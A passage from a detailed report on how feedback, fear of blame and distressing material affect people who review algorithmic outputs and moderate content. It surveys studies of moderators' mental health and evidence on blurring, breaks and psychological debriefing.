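The EDPS checklist includes a similar step for serious failures, root-cause analysis, which is a systematic search for their underlying reasons. Organisations should then put the lessons into technical measures and training. The checklist also suggests re-evaluating the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete. Feedback goes out of date in the same way. For example, advice to distrust marks on blank addresses will mislead reviewers once the developers have fixed that fault.

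### Does feedback improve performance?

Feedback improves performance on average, but it often fails and can do harm. In *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (1996), the psychologists Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi combined 607 effect sizes from studies with 23,663 observations. The average gain was 0.41 standard deviations, which is small to moderate, but feedback made performance worse in more than a third of the comparisons. The researchers could not explain this by chance or by whether the feedback was positive or negative.

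Their explanation is that feedback works less well the more it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. A reviewer who hears that she overlooked a line in the payment history can look there next time, but if she hears that she is the weakest in the team, she may spend the afternoon thinking about her standing. The tasks in the meta-analysis varied widely, so its average can't predict the gain for a benefits reviewer, but it is a strong reason to check whether feedback helps instead of assuming that it does.

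Most evidence from professional work comes from healthcare. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviewed 292 randomised studies in which someone measured health professionals' practice against a standard and gave them the results. Most recipients were doctors, and the most common targets were prescribing and ordering tests. In the studies that compared feedback with no feedback, the share of cases handled as recommended rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). The median improvement was 2.7 points, and a quarter of the results showed no gain or a decline. Cochrane rates the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Many studies combined feedback with teaching or reminders.

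Several features went with larger effects:

- data about the individual's own practice instead of the team's;
- comparison with top performers or a benchmark;
- a respected colleague who already knew the recipient;
- conversation as well as written results;
- an action plan with specific advice.

Professionals who performed worse at the start also improved more. Comparing professionals with the average of all their peers showed no significant effect, and neither did drawing up the action plan jointly. Repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects, which the researchers had not expected. These findings come from comparing trials that differed in other ways, so they don't show that a monthly session works less well than a single one. They do suggest that an office should not keep holding sessions just because they are scheduled.

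The finding about respected colleagues is relevant to who should lead the session. A supervisor has the authority to change a quota or report a fault, but if he also writes the reviewer's appraisal, she has a reason to hide her doubts. An experienced colleague could discuss the files with her, and the supervisor could receive only the faults and the agreed change. Comparing reviewers with top performers is also riskier here than in a hospital with thousands of prescriptions to count, because the top performers on 20 test cases may only have been lucky. A fixed benchmark or a well-reasoned example is safer.

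Reviewing software output also differs from prescribing. In the trials, researchers knew which practice they wanted more of, whereas a reviewer has to accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. Feedback on only one kind of mistake can improve one skill and weaken the other. If she hears only about the false marks she missed, for example, she may start rejecting sound ones. The supervisor should therefore give her both error rates, or at least discuss both kinds of mistake. The evidence Cochrane analysed runs only to June 2020, so it can't show how people respond to feedback on their use of current AI systems.

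### Feedback that punishes disagreement

In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to examine why advisers in Poland's employment service were reluctant to reject a profiling algorithm's results, even when they were critical of the algorithm. They found that this reluctance depended on context. They discuss ambiguous aims and electronic surveillance at the policy level, and working conditions and the way managers passed the policy on to staff within the offices.

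A staff handbook disclosed the surveillance, stating that the system recorded any change, even a correction of data, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of the study. Early statistics reported by AlgorithmWatch show that advisers overrode just under 1 in 100 results. They overrode so few mainly because they lacked time, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

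That figure could have misled a manager into thinking that the algorithm worked. In a government evaluation, 44% of local offices called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also describe hidden practices by which staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. The computer interview gave advisers a chance to do this, since they had to match a job seeker's own words to a fixed list, with 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. Picking a different option could have changed the profile the computer calculated, without leaving an override in the record. Such a workaround may help one job seeker, but it also hides the fault from anyone who could fix it.

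A later article on the same system, *How Context Matters*, identifies four types of factors that shaped oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Kinder supervisors would therefore have addressed only one part of the problem. The government abandoned profiling after auditors and campaigners criticised it and the Constitutional Court ruled on it.

Fear of punishment changes how sure a reviewer needs to be before she overrides. Let *p* be her estimate of the chance that an output is wrong, *k*ₒ the cost to her of a wrong override, and *k*ₐ the cost to her of wrongly accepting an output. If she minimises her own expected cost, she overrides only when

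*p* > *k*ₒ ÷ (*k*ₒ + *k*ₐ)

If the penalty for a wrong override is the same as for a wrong acceptance, the reviewer overrides whenever she thinks the output is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for a wrong override is nine times as large, she needs to be 90% sure the output is wrong. If she faces no penalty for a wrong acceptance because everyone blames the computer, accepting is always safest for her. Real people don't calculate like this, but the direction of the effect is clear. Even without a formal reprimand, extra paperwork for each override, or a supervisor who asks "why?" only about overrides, raises *k*ₒ.

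Supervisors were more directly involved in child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report of suspected abuse or neglect a foster-care risk score like the one in Grimon and Mills's trial. A call screener gathers information, sees the score and recommends whether to investigate. In the arrangement researchers studied, the highest scores led to an investigation by default, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval to override that default.

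Needing approval to override the tool might have discouraged screeners from disagreeing with it, but it didn't stop them. A technical fault had caused the tool to show some wrong scores, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared with the correct ones. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed approval to override it. The study can't show how many more errors they would have challenged without that requirement. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) observed and interviewed workers who used the tool, and found that organisational pressures and incentives influenced how far they relied on it.

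A supervisor who only approves decisions in advance also gets a lopsided view of a screener's work. He hears her reasons for not investigating a high-scoring family, but she doesn't have to justify following a high score. To give her useful feedback, he would also need to discuss some cases where she followed a high score and some low-scoring reports that nobody investigated. For the uninvestigated reports, he may have little to go on except whether someone reports the family again.

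### Just culture and its limits

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that an organisation should not punish reviewers for making a mistake, but that this "does not mean that an assessor should not face consequences for incorrect decisions". The aviation principle of just culture helps to reconcile these seemingly contradictory statements. Under a just culture, an organisation doesn't punish honest errors, so that people report them and others can learn from them. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, on reporting safety incidents in civil aviation, protects decisions that are in keeping with a person's training and experience, but not gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

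One common check is to ask whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in that situation. Suppose a reviewer in the benefits office wrongly clears a claimant because two registers disagree and she trusts the older one. If most of her colleagues would have trusted it too, the office should correct the guidance. If she keeps making the mistake after clear advice, she may need more training or different work. These consequences are not punishments. Discipline would be appropriate if she cleared a friend's file or recorded a phone call she never made.

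Harder cases lie in between. A reviewer may have 40 files left at the end of her shift, and when her manager refuses to extend it, she approves them all in four minutes without opening them. In the log, this looks like negligence. Once the supervisor learns of the manager's refusal, the same check applies to the manager.

The aviation principle of not punishing honest errors has several weaknesses when employers apply it to office work. Whoever decides which errors were honest usually knows how the case ended, which can make a reasonable decision look careless. An outsider or a panel can judge this more fairly than a supervisor who set the reviewer's workload. Employers also can't promise reviewers immunity from courts or professional regulators. A claimant who lost her rent money still needs payment and an apology, even if the mistake was honest.

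Aviation also relies heavily on people reporting their own errors. Pilots in the United States have been able to do this confidentially since 1976, through a system run by NASA. Pilots often know when they have descended too low, but a reviewer who wrongly stopped a payment may never suspect it, so an office that relied on voluntary reports would hear about only a few of its mistakes. It would still need test cases and re-reviews. It would also need a rule on who sees the results, because reviewers will treat the tests as a trap if they think a missed one will count against them at appraisal.

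Sparing the reviewer also doesn't settle who should answer for the harm. Wagner cites suggestions that companies blamed drivers for accidents when the self-driving software was at fault. Green (2022) argues that policies requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies escape accountability for harm caused by algorithms. He proposes that an agency first justify its use of the algorithm, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and then obtain democratic approval. In the benefits office, a supervisor who finds the same false mark in six reviewers' files should be able to report it to whoever bought the software and get a written answer.

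## How distressing cases affect reviewers and their decisions

Reviewers can suffer harm from what they see and from what they have to decide. A moderator who watches a video of a killing did nothing to cause it, and she can usually tell at once that the video must be removed. A benefits reviewer may never see anything violent, but she may stop a family's income and later learn that they lost their home. Child-protection screeners face both problems because they read about injured children and decide whether anyone will visit them. An employer has to know which problem a reviewer has, because reducing her hours of violent video won't help if she can't forgive herself for a decision.

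Research on content moderators has mostly examined the effects of the distressing material they view. Evidence about the effects of being responsible for decisions comes mainly from child protection, and applying it to benefits staff is an inference based on the similarity of the jobs.

### Five conditions and how researchers measure them

People often call all of these conditions trauma, but they have different causes and call for different help.

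| Condition | What it is | Usual measures |
|---|---|---|
| Acute distress | Fear, disgust or upset during a case or soon after it, which often passes | Ratings of current anxiety; stress hormones in saliva |
| Secondary traumatic stress | Trauma symptoms, such as unwanted images, that arise from exposure to what happened to others | Questionnaires such as the 17-item Secondary and Vicarious Trauma Scale |
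| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | A psychiatric diagnosis that requires intrusive memories, avoidance, darker moods or beliefs, and heightened alertness for more than a month | A clinical interview; questionnaires such as the PDS-5 and PCL-5 only screen for it |
| Burnout | Exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of achieving little after long stress at work | The Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire |
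| Moral injury | Lasting distress at taking part in something one believes wrong, or failing to prevent it | Interviews; scales first written for soldiers, such as the Moral Injury Events Scale |

Several studies of moderators use the CORE-10, a questionnaire with ten questions about the past week. Each answer scores 0 to 4, and a total of 25 or more indicates severe distress. The questions cover trauma, anxiety, depression, physical problems and daily functioning, so a high score doesn't show which condition a person has or whether their work caused it.

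Secondary traumatic stress and PTSD overlap. The DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, lists repeated or extreme exposure to the details of other people's trauma as a possible cause of PTSD. *I've Seen Enough* explains that exposure through a screen counts only when it is part of someone's work. A moderator can therefore be diagnosed with PTSD after watching clips that would not count if she had watched them outside work.

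Moral injury concerns responsibility more than exposure to distressing cases. The review *Second Victims in Industries beyond Healthcare* describes a survey in which child-protection professionals in two counties reported events where people or systems harmed those they were meant to protect. Most blamed a lack of resources, and some blamed laws and procedures. They reported emotional distress and named quitting as a major consequence. The survey did not cover benefits staff, but a benefits reviewer who lets fraud flags stand because her manager discourages overrides could suffer in the same way.

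### How many moderators are affected?

Three recent publications give the most useful figures. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed one company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, surveyed people who had moderated for Meta, TikTok and other platforms in Africa, and interviewed 15 of them. *I've Seen Enough* used clinical interviews only for its small American sample.

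| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators, mostly in Asia | None | 24% had moderate or worse distress (CORE-10) |
| Abdelkadir and colleagues | 134 current and former moderators | None of their own; they used Spence and DeMarco's scores | 55% were in the two highest bands of distress (CORE-10) |
| *I've Seen Enough*, international | 166 moderators | None | 25.9% had probable PTSD and 48.5% probable depression (questionnaires) |
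| *I've Seen Enough*, United States | 19 moderators | 26 data labellers and technical-support workers | PTSD: 26.3% against 15.4% by questionnaire, 5.3% against 0% by interview |

The first two results appear to use different cutoffs for "moderate to severe". Spence and DeMarco apparently include every score from 15 up, while Abdelkadir and colleagues start at about 20. The actual gap between the two workforces is therefore wider than the reported difference between 24% and 55%.

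Part of this gap arises because about 62% of the African participants had left moderation, and former moderators tended to be worse off. Among TikTok moderators, the average CORE-10 score was 17.2 for current staff and 21.1 for former staff. Spence and DeMarco's participants averaged 10.7, so comparing only current staff reduces the gap from 11 points to 6.5. The African participants also differed from Spence and DeMarco's in employer, platform and recruitment, so region alone may not explain the remaining gap.

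Abdelkadir and colleagues found more distress among former moderators than current ones and conclude that the work does lasting damage. They may be right, but the people most affected may also have been the first to leave. Unemployment probably contributes too, since former moderators who had found different work scored 4.1 points lower on distress than those who had not, after adjustment for other factors. Only a study that follows the same people before, during and after the job could separate these explanations.

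Whether moderators worked for Meta or TikTok made no significant difference once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Before adjustment, Meta moderators looked worse off, with 78% in the two highest bands against a published 47% for TikTok moderators. The counts in the paper imply that 47% is the figure for former TikTok moderators only, and that the figure for all of them is 38%. The 47% is still the fairer comparison, because all the Meta participants were former staff.

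### What samples and questionnaires cannot show

A survey about distress will exaggerate the problem if distressed moderators are keener than others to answer it. Spence and DeMarco raise this possibility about earlier surveys that recruited anonymous participants online, in which 34.6% had moderate or worse distress. Their own figure of 24% fits that explanation, but their participants were also younger, more often male, and newer to the job.

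Spence and DeMarco's response rate limits how far self-selection could have changed their result. About 39 of the 160 people who replied had moderate or worse distress. If none of the 40 who did not reply were that distressed, the true share was about 20%, and if all of them were, it was about 40%. Nobody can calculate such limits for the African survey, because the researchers recruited through moderators' online groups and don't know how many people saw the invitation. Even with a high response rate, a survey of current staff misses anyone who resigned because of the work.

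Screening questionnaires can also overestimate how many moderators have PTSD. In the American sample, five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but trained interviewers diagnosed it in only one. Such a gap is normal when a condition is uncommon. If 5 moderators in 100 have PTSD, and a questionnaire flags 90% of them but also 20% of everyone else, it will flag about 23 or 24 people, of whom only four or five have the disorder.

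The questionnaire is still useful for deciding who should see a clinician, and people above the cut-off may be suffering even if they don't have PTSD. But 26% is not the share who have PTSD, and the 5% figure is also uncertain because it is based on one case in 19. By the Wilson method, that result is consistent with a true rate from about 1% to 25%.

Interviewers also rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe, averaging about 5 points out of 80, against 0.04 for the comparison workers. The study reports this as a large difference (*d* = 1.50). However, interviewers rated symptoms only in people whose experiences qualified as trauma, and only one comparison worker's did. The others seem to have been given scores of zero, which made some difference almost certain. The depression findings don't have this flaw. Interviewers found a current mood disorder in three moderators and none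 of the comparison workers, though with so few people, one or two cases could change the result.

None of the three publications assessed people before they started moderating, so none can show that the work caused their symptoms. The apparent effect of moderation also depends on which job it is compared with. Half of the 89 people at Spence and DeMarco's company who had moved from customer support to moderation said that their wellbeing had improved. In *I've Seen Enough*, hazardous drinking was more common among the comparison workers (38.5%) than among the moderators (10.5%).

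Estimates vary just as much in better-studied jobs. *Personal trauma history and secondary traumatic stress in mental health professionals*, a systematic review, lists rates of secondary traumatic stress from 19.2% to 70%. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024), a case report from a Barcelona hospital, shows that a moderator can develop PTSD, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Employers can reasonably plan for a sizeable minority of moderators to need a clinical assessment, but they can't predict from these studies how many will have a disorder.

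### The diagnoses in Kenya

The best-known figures come from a lawsuit against Meta and its contractor, Samasource Kenya. Dr Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, diagnosed PTSD and other conditions in more than 140 former Facebook moderators, as Stockwell (2024) reported in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*. The moderators' lawyers filed his reports as evidence with the employment court on 4 December 2024.

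Kanyanya examined 140 of the 185 claimants in the case, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he wrote that many were "still in a precarious emotional state" about a year after they stopped moderating.

A psychiatrist can ask what someone's symptoms relate to and look for other explanations, which a questionnaire can't do. This psychiatrist's findings are serious evidence that the moderators he examined were ill, but they don't show how common such illness is among moderators in general. Those he examined had joined a lawsuit over the harm, he wrote his reports to support their claim, and he had no comparison group. These limitations don't make the diagnoses wrong, but a second assessment by a doctor neither side had chosen would make them more convincing.

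Press reports also tend to combine the diagnoses. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* lists severe PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder for the group as a whole. A short news item, *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*, puts the share with severe PTSD symptoms at 81%. Anyone who quotes the figure of 140 should therefore check the medical reports before presenting it as 140 cases of severe PTSD.

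### Data workers, AI testers and caseworkers

People who label data for AI systems may see much the same material as moderators. Workers at Samasource, now called Sama, labelled written descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for the safety screening of ChatGPT, according to Abdelkadir and colleagues. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, reports that many data labellers get no psychological support while they face impossible targets, wage deductions and extensive surveillance. Similar exposure makes similar harm likely, but the rates found among moderators may not apply to labellers. Labelling harmless data probably carries much less risk, so *I've Seen Enough* could include people who do that work in its comparison group.

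AI red-teamers don't only review harmful content, as moderators do, but may also have to write what an abuser would write. *When Testing AI Tests Us* describes how they use their imagination to get around a model's safeguards, record the disturbing result, judge how harmful it could be, and then start again. The paper compares red-teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and moderators. These comparisons give good reasons to expect harm, including some that moderators don't experience, but they don't measure it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) likewise found little empirical research on the psychological effects of red-teaming, and adds that volunteers and crowdworkers have only the protection that organisers choose to provide.

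Researchers know more about child protection. In *Association between Work-Related Trauma Exposure and Posttraumatic Stress Symptoms*, Kataoka and Nishi (2021) surveyed 140 child welfare workers in Japan using the PCL-5, a questionnaire on posttraumatic stress symptoms scored out of 80. Workers who had seen a parent violently injure a child or the other parent scored about 12 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 2 to 22). Screeners who work from telephone reports rarely see such violence, so the finding may not apply even to other jobs in child protection.

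The screener does share another source of strain. *Exploring the health of child protection workers* describes people who make quick decisions on complicated cases with little background information, and whose mistakes bring public and media scrutiny. A benefits reviewer also decides quickly and may do serious harm, but newspapers seldom report her mistakes. She may worry less about blame than a screener does but still feel guilty about a family she never met.

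### Does distress change decisions?

Distress could make a reviewer worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, so that she rejects more right ones and accepts more wrong ones. It could also change how much evidence she needs before she acts. If a moderator becomes numb to violence, she will leave up more clips that break the rules, but she will also remove fewer harmless ones. Her employer can't distinguish numbness from poor attention unless it counts both kinds of mistake.

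The most direct evidence comes from child protection. In *The influence of clinicians' previous trauma exposure on their assessment* (Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2010), 96 child welfare workers met actors who played out a family's situation, then completed the risk assessments used in Ontario. Workers who had experienced more trauma at work, or who had more stress or post-traumatic symptoms, were less likely to judge the child to be at risk. Age and education made no difference to their assessments.

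The result doesn't show whether the distressed workers missed danger or the others saw danger that wasn't there. The workers were probably volunteers, and the study compared people who already differed, so something other than distress could explain their judgements. None of the workers had an algorithm's score to accept or reject. Regehr and colleagues concluded that workers should consult others when they assess risk, which is sensible whatever the explanation.

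The systematic review *Which Factors in a Child Welfare Worker's Environment Influence Their Decision-Making* (Gibbs, Coughlan and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in neglect cases. Its nine studies of stress and workload consistently suggested that workers under strain needed stronger grounds before they intervened. Two of the studies described workers who had become desensitised and begun to treat neglect as normal. In another, student social workers who felt overwhelmed by a mother's vulnerability risked overlooking the harm to her baby.

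Some of this may be due to heavy caseloads rather than distress. A team with too many cases has to turn some away, and one worker said they had time only for those most in need. Gibbs and colleagues also found that workers intervened more readily after the media had covered a notorious neglect case. Fear of blame may therefore lead a screener to act sooner, while numbness leads her to act later, and an average across the team could hide both effects.

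Long exposure may numb moderators, but *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of software that softens hate speech, notes that it may instead make them more sensitive, in which case they might remove too much. The researchers measured neither effect. Avoidance, a common symptom, could also affect decisions. A moderator who looks away from a clip may miss the caption that shows it is news footage, but this is an inference from the symptom, and no one has shown that it happens often.

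Researchers have studied attention and speed more in laboratories than in review work. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski, in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, gave 42 university students problems with objectively correct answers, both under acute stress and in a calmer condition, and concluded that stress impairs decisions. But a few minutes of stress in a laboratory differ from months of viewing abuse images, and the experiment can't show whether distressed reviewers would rush to get a file off the screen or slow down because they can't concentrate.

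None of these studies exposed reviewers to distressing material and then counted how often they accepted wrong outputs. The belief that distress makes people defer to the machine therefore rests on research into effort, fatigue and confidence:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correction took extra effort. An exhausted reviewer may find any correction an effort.
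- A review from 2019, *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, reports that clinicians are least likely to catch a generally reliable system's errors when they are doing several things at once at the end of a shift.
- In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, however, fatigue had no effect on how well people took over from an automated system. With more highly automated systems, people with a heavier workload did so less accurately.
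- People who are less confident tend to seek more advice, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions*. If distress weakens a reviewer's confidence, she may rely more on the machine, or she may ask a colleague.

An organisation could look for the effect by comparing catch rates on its test files that happen to follow a distressing case with catch rates on the rest. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, it would need about 360 answers in each group, so only a large team could do this within a few months. The organisation shouldn't show reviewers upsetting material just to make this comparison, and it should report the results for the team as a whole.

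### What raises or lowers the risk

More frequent exposure to distressing content seems to do more harm. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, moderators who saw such content daily scored 4.5 points higher on the CORE-10 than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. The researchers call this a dose–response effect, but the two less exposed groups differed by only about 0.2 points, which looks more like a jump at daily exposure than a steady rise. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because the survey asked about content that moderators found distressing, and someone who is already unwell may find more content distressing.

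*I've Seen Enough* found that hours spent on distressing content did not predict PTSD or depression. Most participants spent about four hours a day or less on it, so the study could hardly have detected the effects of eight hours. The result doesn't give employers a good reason to remove a daily limit.

Moderators often have little control over what they see. According to Abdelkadir and colleagues, African moderators can't skip an item even when it is too graphic, and some watch videos at double speed to get through them all. *I've Seen Enough* cites research on other occupations that found high demands combined with little freedom to decide to be among the strongest workplace predictors of depression. A strict quota creates this combination, since the next clip arrives whether or not the moderator has recovered from the last.

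Migrant workers' insecurity can extend well beyond the job. Many of the African moderators had moved to another country on short work permits, which expired while their employers delayed the longer ones. One man said his heart failed him whenever he saw a police officer. Without valid papers, moderators couldn't use the annual trip home that their employers owed them. Counselling about violent videos would not have solved these permit problems. The survey did not measure permit status, so it can't show how much of the distress came from them.

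Support from other people is associated with better health. In the international sample of *I've Seen Enough*, moderators who felt more connected to others or had told more people about their work had milder symptoms of PTSD and depression. The American sample showed no significant association, perhaps because it was small. The association may also arise because healthier people find it easier to make friends and talk about their work.

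Secrecy agreements make such talk difficult. One moderator told Abdelkadir and colleagues that "it's as if you are beating us, and then we can't even seek help". *Wellbeing-Centered UX* also lists secrecy agreements among the factors that can worsen the risks and isolate people. Employers have good reason to protect users' private data, but an agreement can do that and still let a moderator tell her husband or doctor what kind of material upset her. Stigma also makes it harder for moderators to talk, because relatives may think that they choose to watch pornography.

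The strongest predictor of symptoms in *I've Seen Enough* was a habit of negative thoughts, such as "I am a failure". Depressed people have such thoughts as part of the illness, so this finding is less informative than it sounds. Negative thoughts also predicted symptoms three months later, but the analysis apparently did not adjust for how ill people were at the start. An employer that used the finding to screen out applicants who have such thoughts might reject people who would have coped, and its quotas and secrecy agreements would still harm those it hired.

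## Psychological care before, during and after exposure

Employers can reduce reviewers' exposure to distressing material, give them time to recover, and arrange treatment for those who become ill. Making staff talk through a distressing event soon afterwards, as many employers have done, did not prevent illness in trials and may have made some people worse.

### Before the work starts

Someone applying for a moderation job needs to know what she will see, how often, and what she can do if it becomes too much. The employer can describe in words the kinds of violence and abuse, how many such items arrive on an ordinary day and on a bad one, and whether they have sound. It should not show shocking footage at interviews, because that would expose people who never get the job. An hour with a current moderator, without a manager present, would probably help more than a brochure. A benefits office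 should be just as candid with applicants, since its reviewers will read about violence in some files and will leave some claimants without money.

Applicants can then consent, but a signature alone does little for them. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) cites a news report that YouTube moderators had to sign a statement acknowledging that the job could give them PTSD. Such a form may protect the employer in court, but consent protects moderators only if they can withdraw it later, for all distressing material or for one kind. They should be able to do this by telling a named person, without giving a reason, and the change should be in place by their next shift.

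A moderator who is allowed to refuse graphic material also needs other work to move to at the same pay. If moderators earn a supplement for the most graphic queue, the employer could keep paying it for a few months after they leave, so that they don't take an immediate pay cut. A contracting firm may have no other work to offer unless its contract with the platform provides for it. Even with these protections, a migrant whose work permit depends on the job may not feel free to refuse.

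### Limits, rotation and the right to skip

A daily limit on distressing material should cover both hours and items. If it covers only hours, a manager can raise the pace and show a moderator as many clips as before. The surveys of moderators don't identify a safe number of hours, so an employer has to start with a cautious limit and adjust it.

The EDPS checklist includes rotating operators across tasks to avoid habituation. Rotation can also protect reviewers' health, but only if the next task is less distressing. Moving a reviewer from videos of killings to videos of child abuse would not help.

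The rota also matters. A moderator with five hours of distressing work a week could do one hour each working day or all five hours on one day. Spence and DeMarco found more distress among moderators who saw distressing content daily than among those who saw it weekly, which favours the second rota. But their survey did not compare rotas, and five hours in a row may be too much. The employer could try two and a half hours on two days and ask the moderators how they slept.

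A right to skip lets a moderator decline a single item without giving a reason, but somebody else then has to watch it. If three people on a shift skip every clip involving children, the fourth may get them all. The employer should therefore check how skipped items are distributed and send them only to people who have agreed to take them. It should not use skips in appraisals. A clip that suggests somebody is in immediate danger must go straight to a person on call.

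### Greyscale, blurring and muted sound

Das and colleagues report that in 2019 Facebook gave its moderators controls to blur images and video or mute the sound. Blurring wounds and faces might make an image less upsetting, but it might also hide what the moderator needs to judge.

Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019), in *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, tested greyscale and blurred images with Google moderators on real review queues. The moderators reviewed ordinary images for two weeks, then spent two weeks with either greyscale images (76 moderators) or blurred ones (37 moderators). They could switch back to the original image when they needed to. Greyscale improved their positive mood, and they still flagged the most violent images effectively. Blurring irritated them and lowered their positive mood. Neither change affected negative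 feelings such as distress.

Das and colleagues tested adjustable blurring on people doing small paid tasks online. Participants sorted images into sexual, graphic and safe. Some saw clear images, some saw a fixed blur, and others could reduce the blur with a slider or reveal small areas by clicking or hovering. A medium fixed blur lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points and a strong one by about 27. The adjustable versions did not significantly change accuracy or speed.

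The slider improved positive mood, and hovering reduced emotional exhaustion. Of those who hovered, 18% agreed that the work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw clear images and 51% of those who had to click. But each participant judged only nine images, three of them harmless, and their answers about exhaustion were predictions based on little experience of the work.

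More recent experiments found no benefit from altering images. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, randomly assigned 309 people to judge 32 images in clear, greyscale or blurred form. They then read neutral articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to them. Altering the images made no significant difference to mood, anxiety or the number of unwanted memories.

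In a second experiment, 365 participants chose the format themselves. Seventy per cent chose clear images, most often because they wanted to judge accurately. Mood and anxiety worsened equally in both groups. Those who chose altered images found their unwanted memories more distressing, perhaps because they were more sensitive to begin with. Yet two-thirds of those who chose greyscale believed it had softened the images. Employers therefore can't treat moderators' praise for such a tool as evidence that it protects them.

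Accuracy barely differed between formats, with participants recognising an average of between 13.4 and 13.7 of 14 clear violations. However, Lewitzka and colleagues had excluded anyone who misjudged more than three of those 14 and had chosen a blur that left the content recognisable, so the comparison could hardly have revealed a large loss of accuracy. Few participants had worked as moderators, and unlike the people in Das's experiment, they could not adjust each image separately.

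Lewitzka and colleagues suspect that greyscale helped the Google moderators because they saw the ordinary images first and so expected it to help. Expectation can't be the whole explanation, since it should have made blurring help too.

Other alterations have reduced negative feelings in the short term. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), blurring part of an image reduced them by an average of 26%, and turning an image into a coloured drawing reduced them by 18%. *Exploring intervention techniques to alleviate negative emotions* reports that cartoon-like video and mixing positive videos into the queue both helped moderators. These experiments were too brief to show the effects after months of work.

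Greyscale and adjustable blurring cost little, so an employer may as well offer them and let moderators adjust them for each item. But it should not use them as a reason to raise the quota or the daily limit. None of these experiments tested muting, but a moderator can watch a clip silently first and turn on the sound only if she needs to hear what people say.

### Cool-down periods

In its checklist, the EDPS lists a formal requirement for cool-down periods after high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions, to sustain both good judgement and wellbeing. It does not specify what triggers a period or how long it lasts. An employer has to settle at least four points:

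- whether a break starts when the reviewer asks for one, automatically after certain kinds of case, or both;
- its minimum length;
- who takes over urgent cases;
- how much the quota falls.

Suppose a moderator who judges 1,000 items in a seven-hour shift starts taking three 15-minute breaks. She loses 45 minutes, or 11% of the shift, so her quota should fall to about 890. If it stays at 1,000, she will have to judge each item faster.

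Reviewers may skip optional breaks when colleagues would have to pick up the work, which is a good reason to make breaks compulsory, at least after the worst cases. Reviewers should still decide how to spend the time. *Awe versus aww* tested whether looking at pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during breaks would help over 300 experienced moderators as they judged 200 invented posts. The build-up of negative emotion probably cancelled most of the effect, so pleasant breaks should not replace a limit on distressing material.

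### The case against compulsory debriefing

Psychological debriefing is a structured session in which people recount a distressing event and their reactions to it. The psychologist and former firefighter Jeffrey Mitchell developed the best-known version in the 1980s for emergency crews. Two leaders usually meet a group one to three days after the event, for one to three hours. They take the group through seven stages: an introduction, the facts, people's thoughts, their emotional reactions, reassurance that such reactions are normal, plans for the future, and a close.

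Employers widely adopted psychological debriefing. According to Rose, Bisson and colleagues (2002), in *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, banks in the UK and Australia and some British police forces made it compulsory because they assumed it would prevent PTSD and perhaps protect them from lawsuits.

Most people recover without treatment. Rose and colleagues cite a study of road accident victims in which 11% showed evidence of PTSD a year later. If an employer debriefed 100 such people, the session could prevent PTSD in at most 11 of them, but all 100 would have to relive the accident.

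The Cochrane review by Rose and colleagues covered 15 trials of single debriefing sessions held within a month of the event. Results from nine of the trials could be combined. The table gives the difference in PTSD symptom severity, in standard deviations. A positive number means the debriefed people had more severe symptoms.

| Time of assessment | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
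| 1 to 4 months | 0.11 | −0.10 to 0.32 |
| 6 to 13 months | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.50 |
| 3 years | 0.17 | −0.34 to 0.67 |

(The published abstract omits the first minus sign, without which the interval would not be centred on 0.11.)

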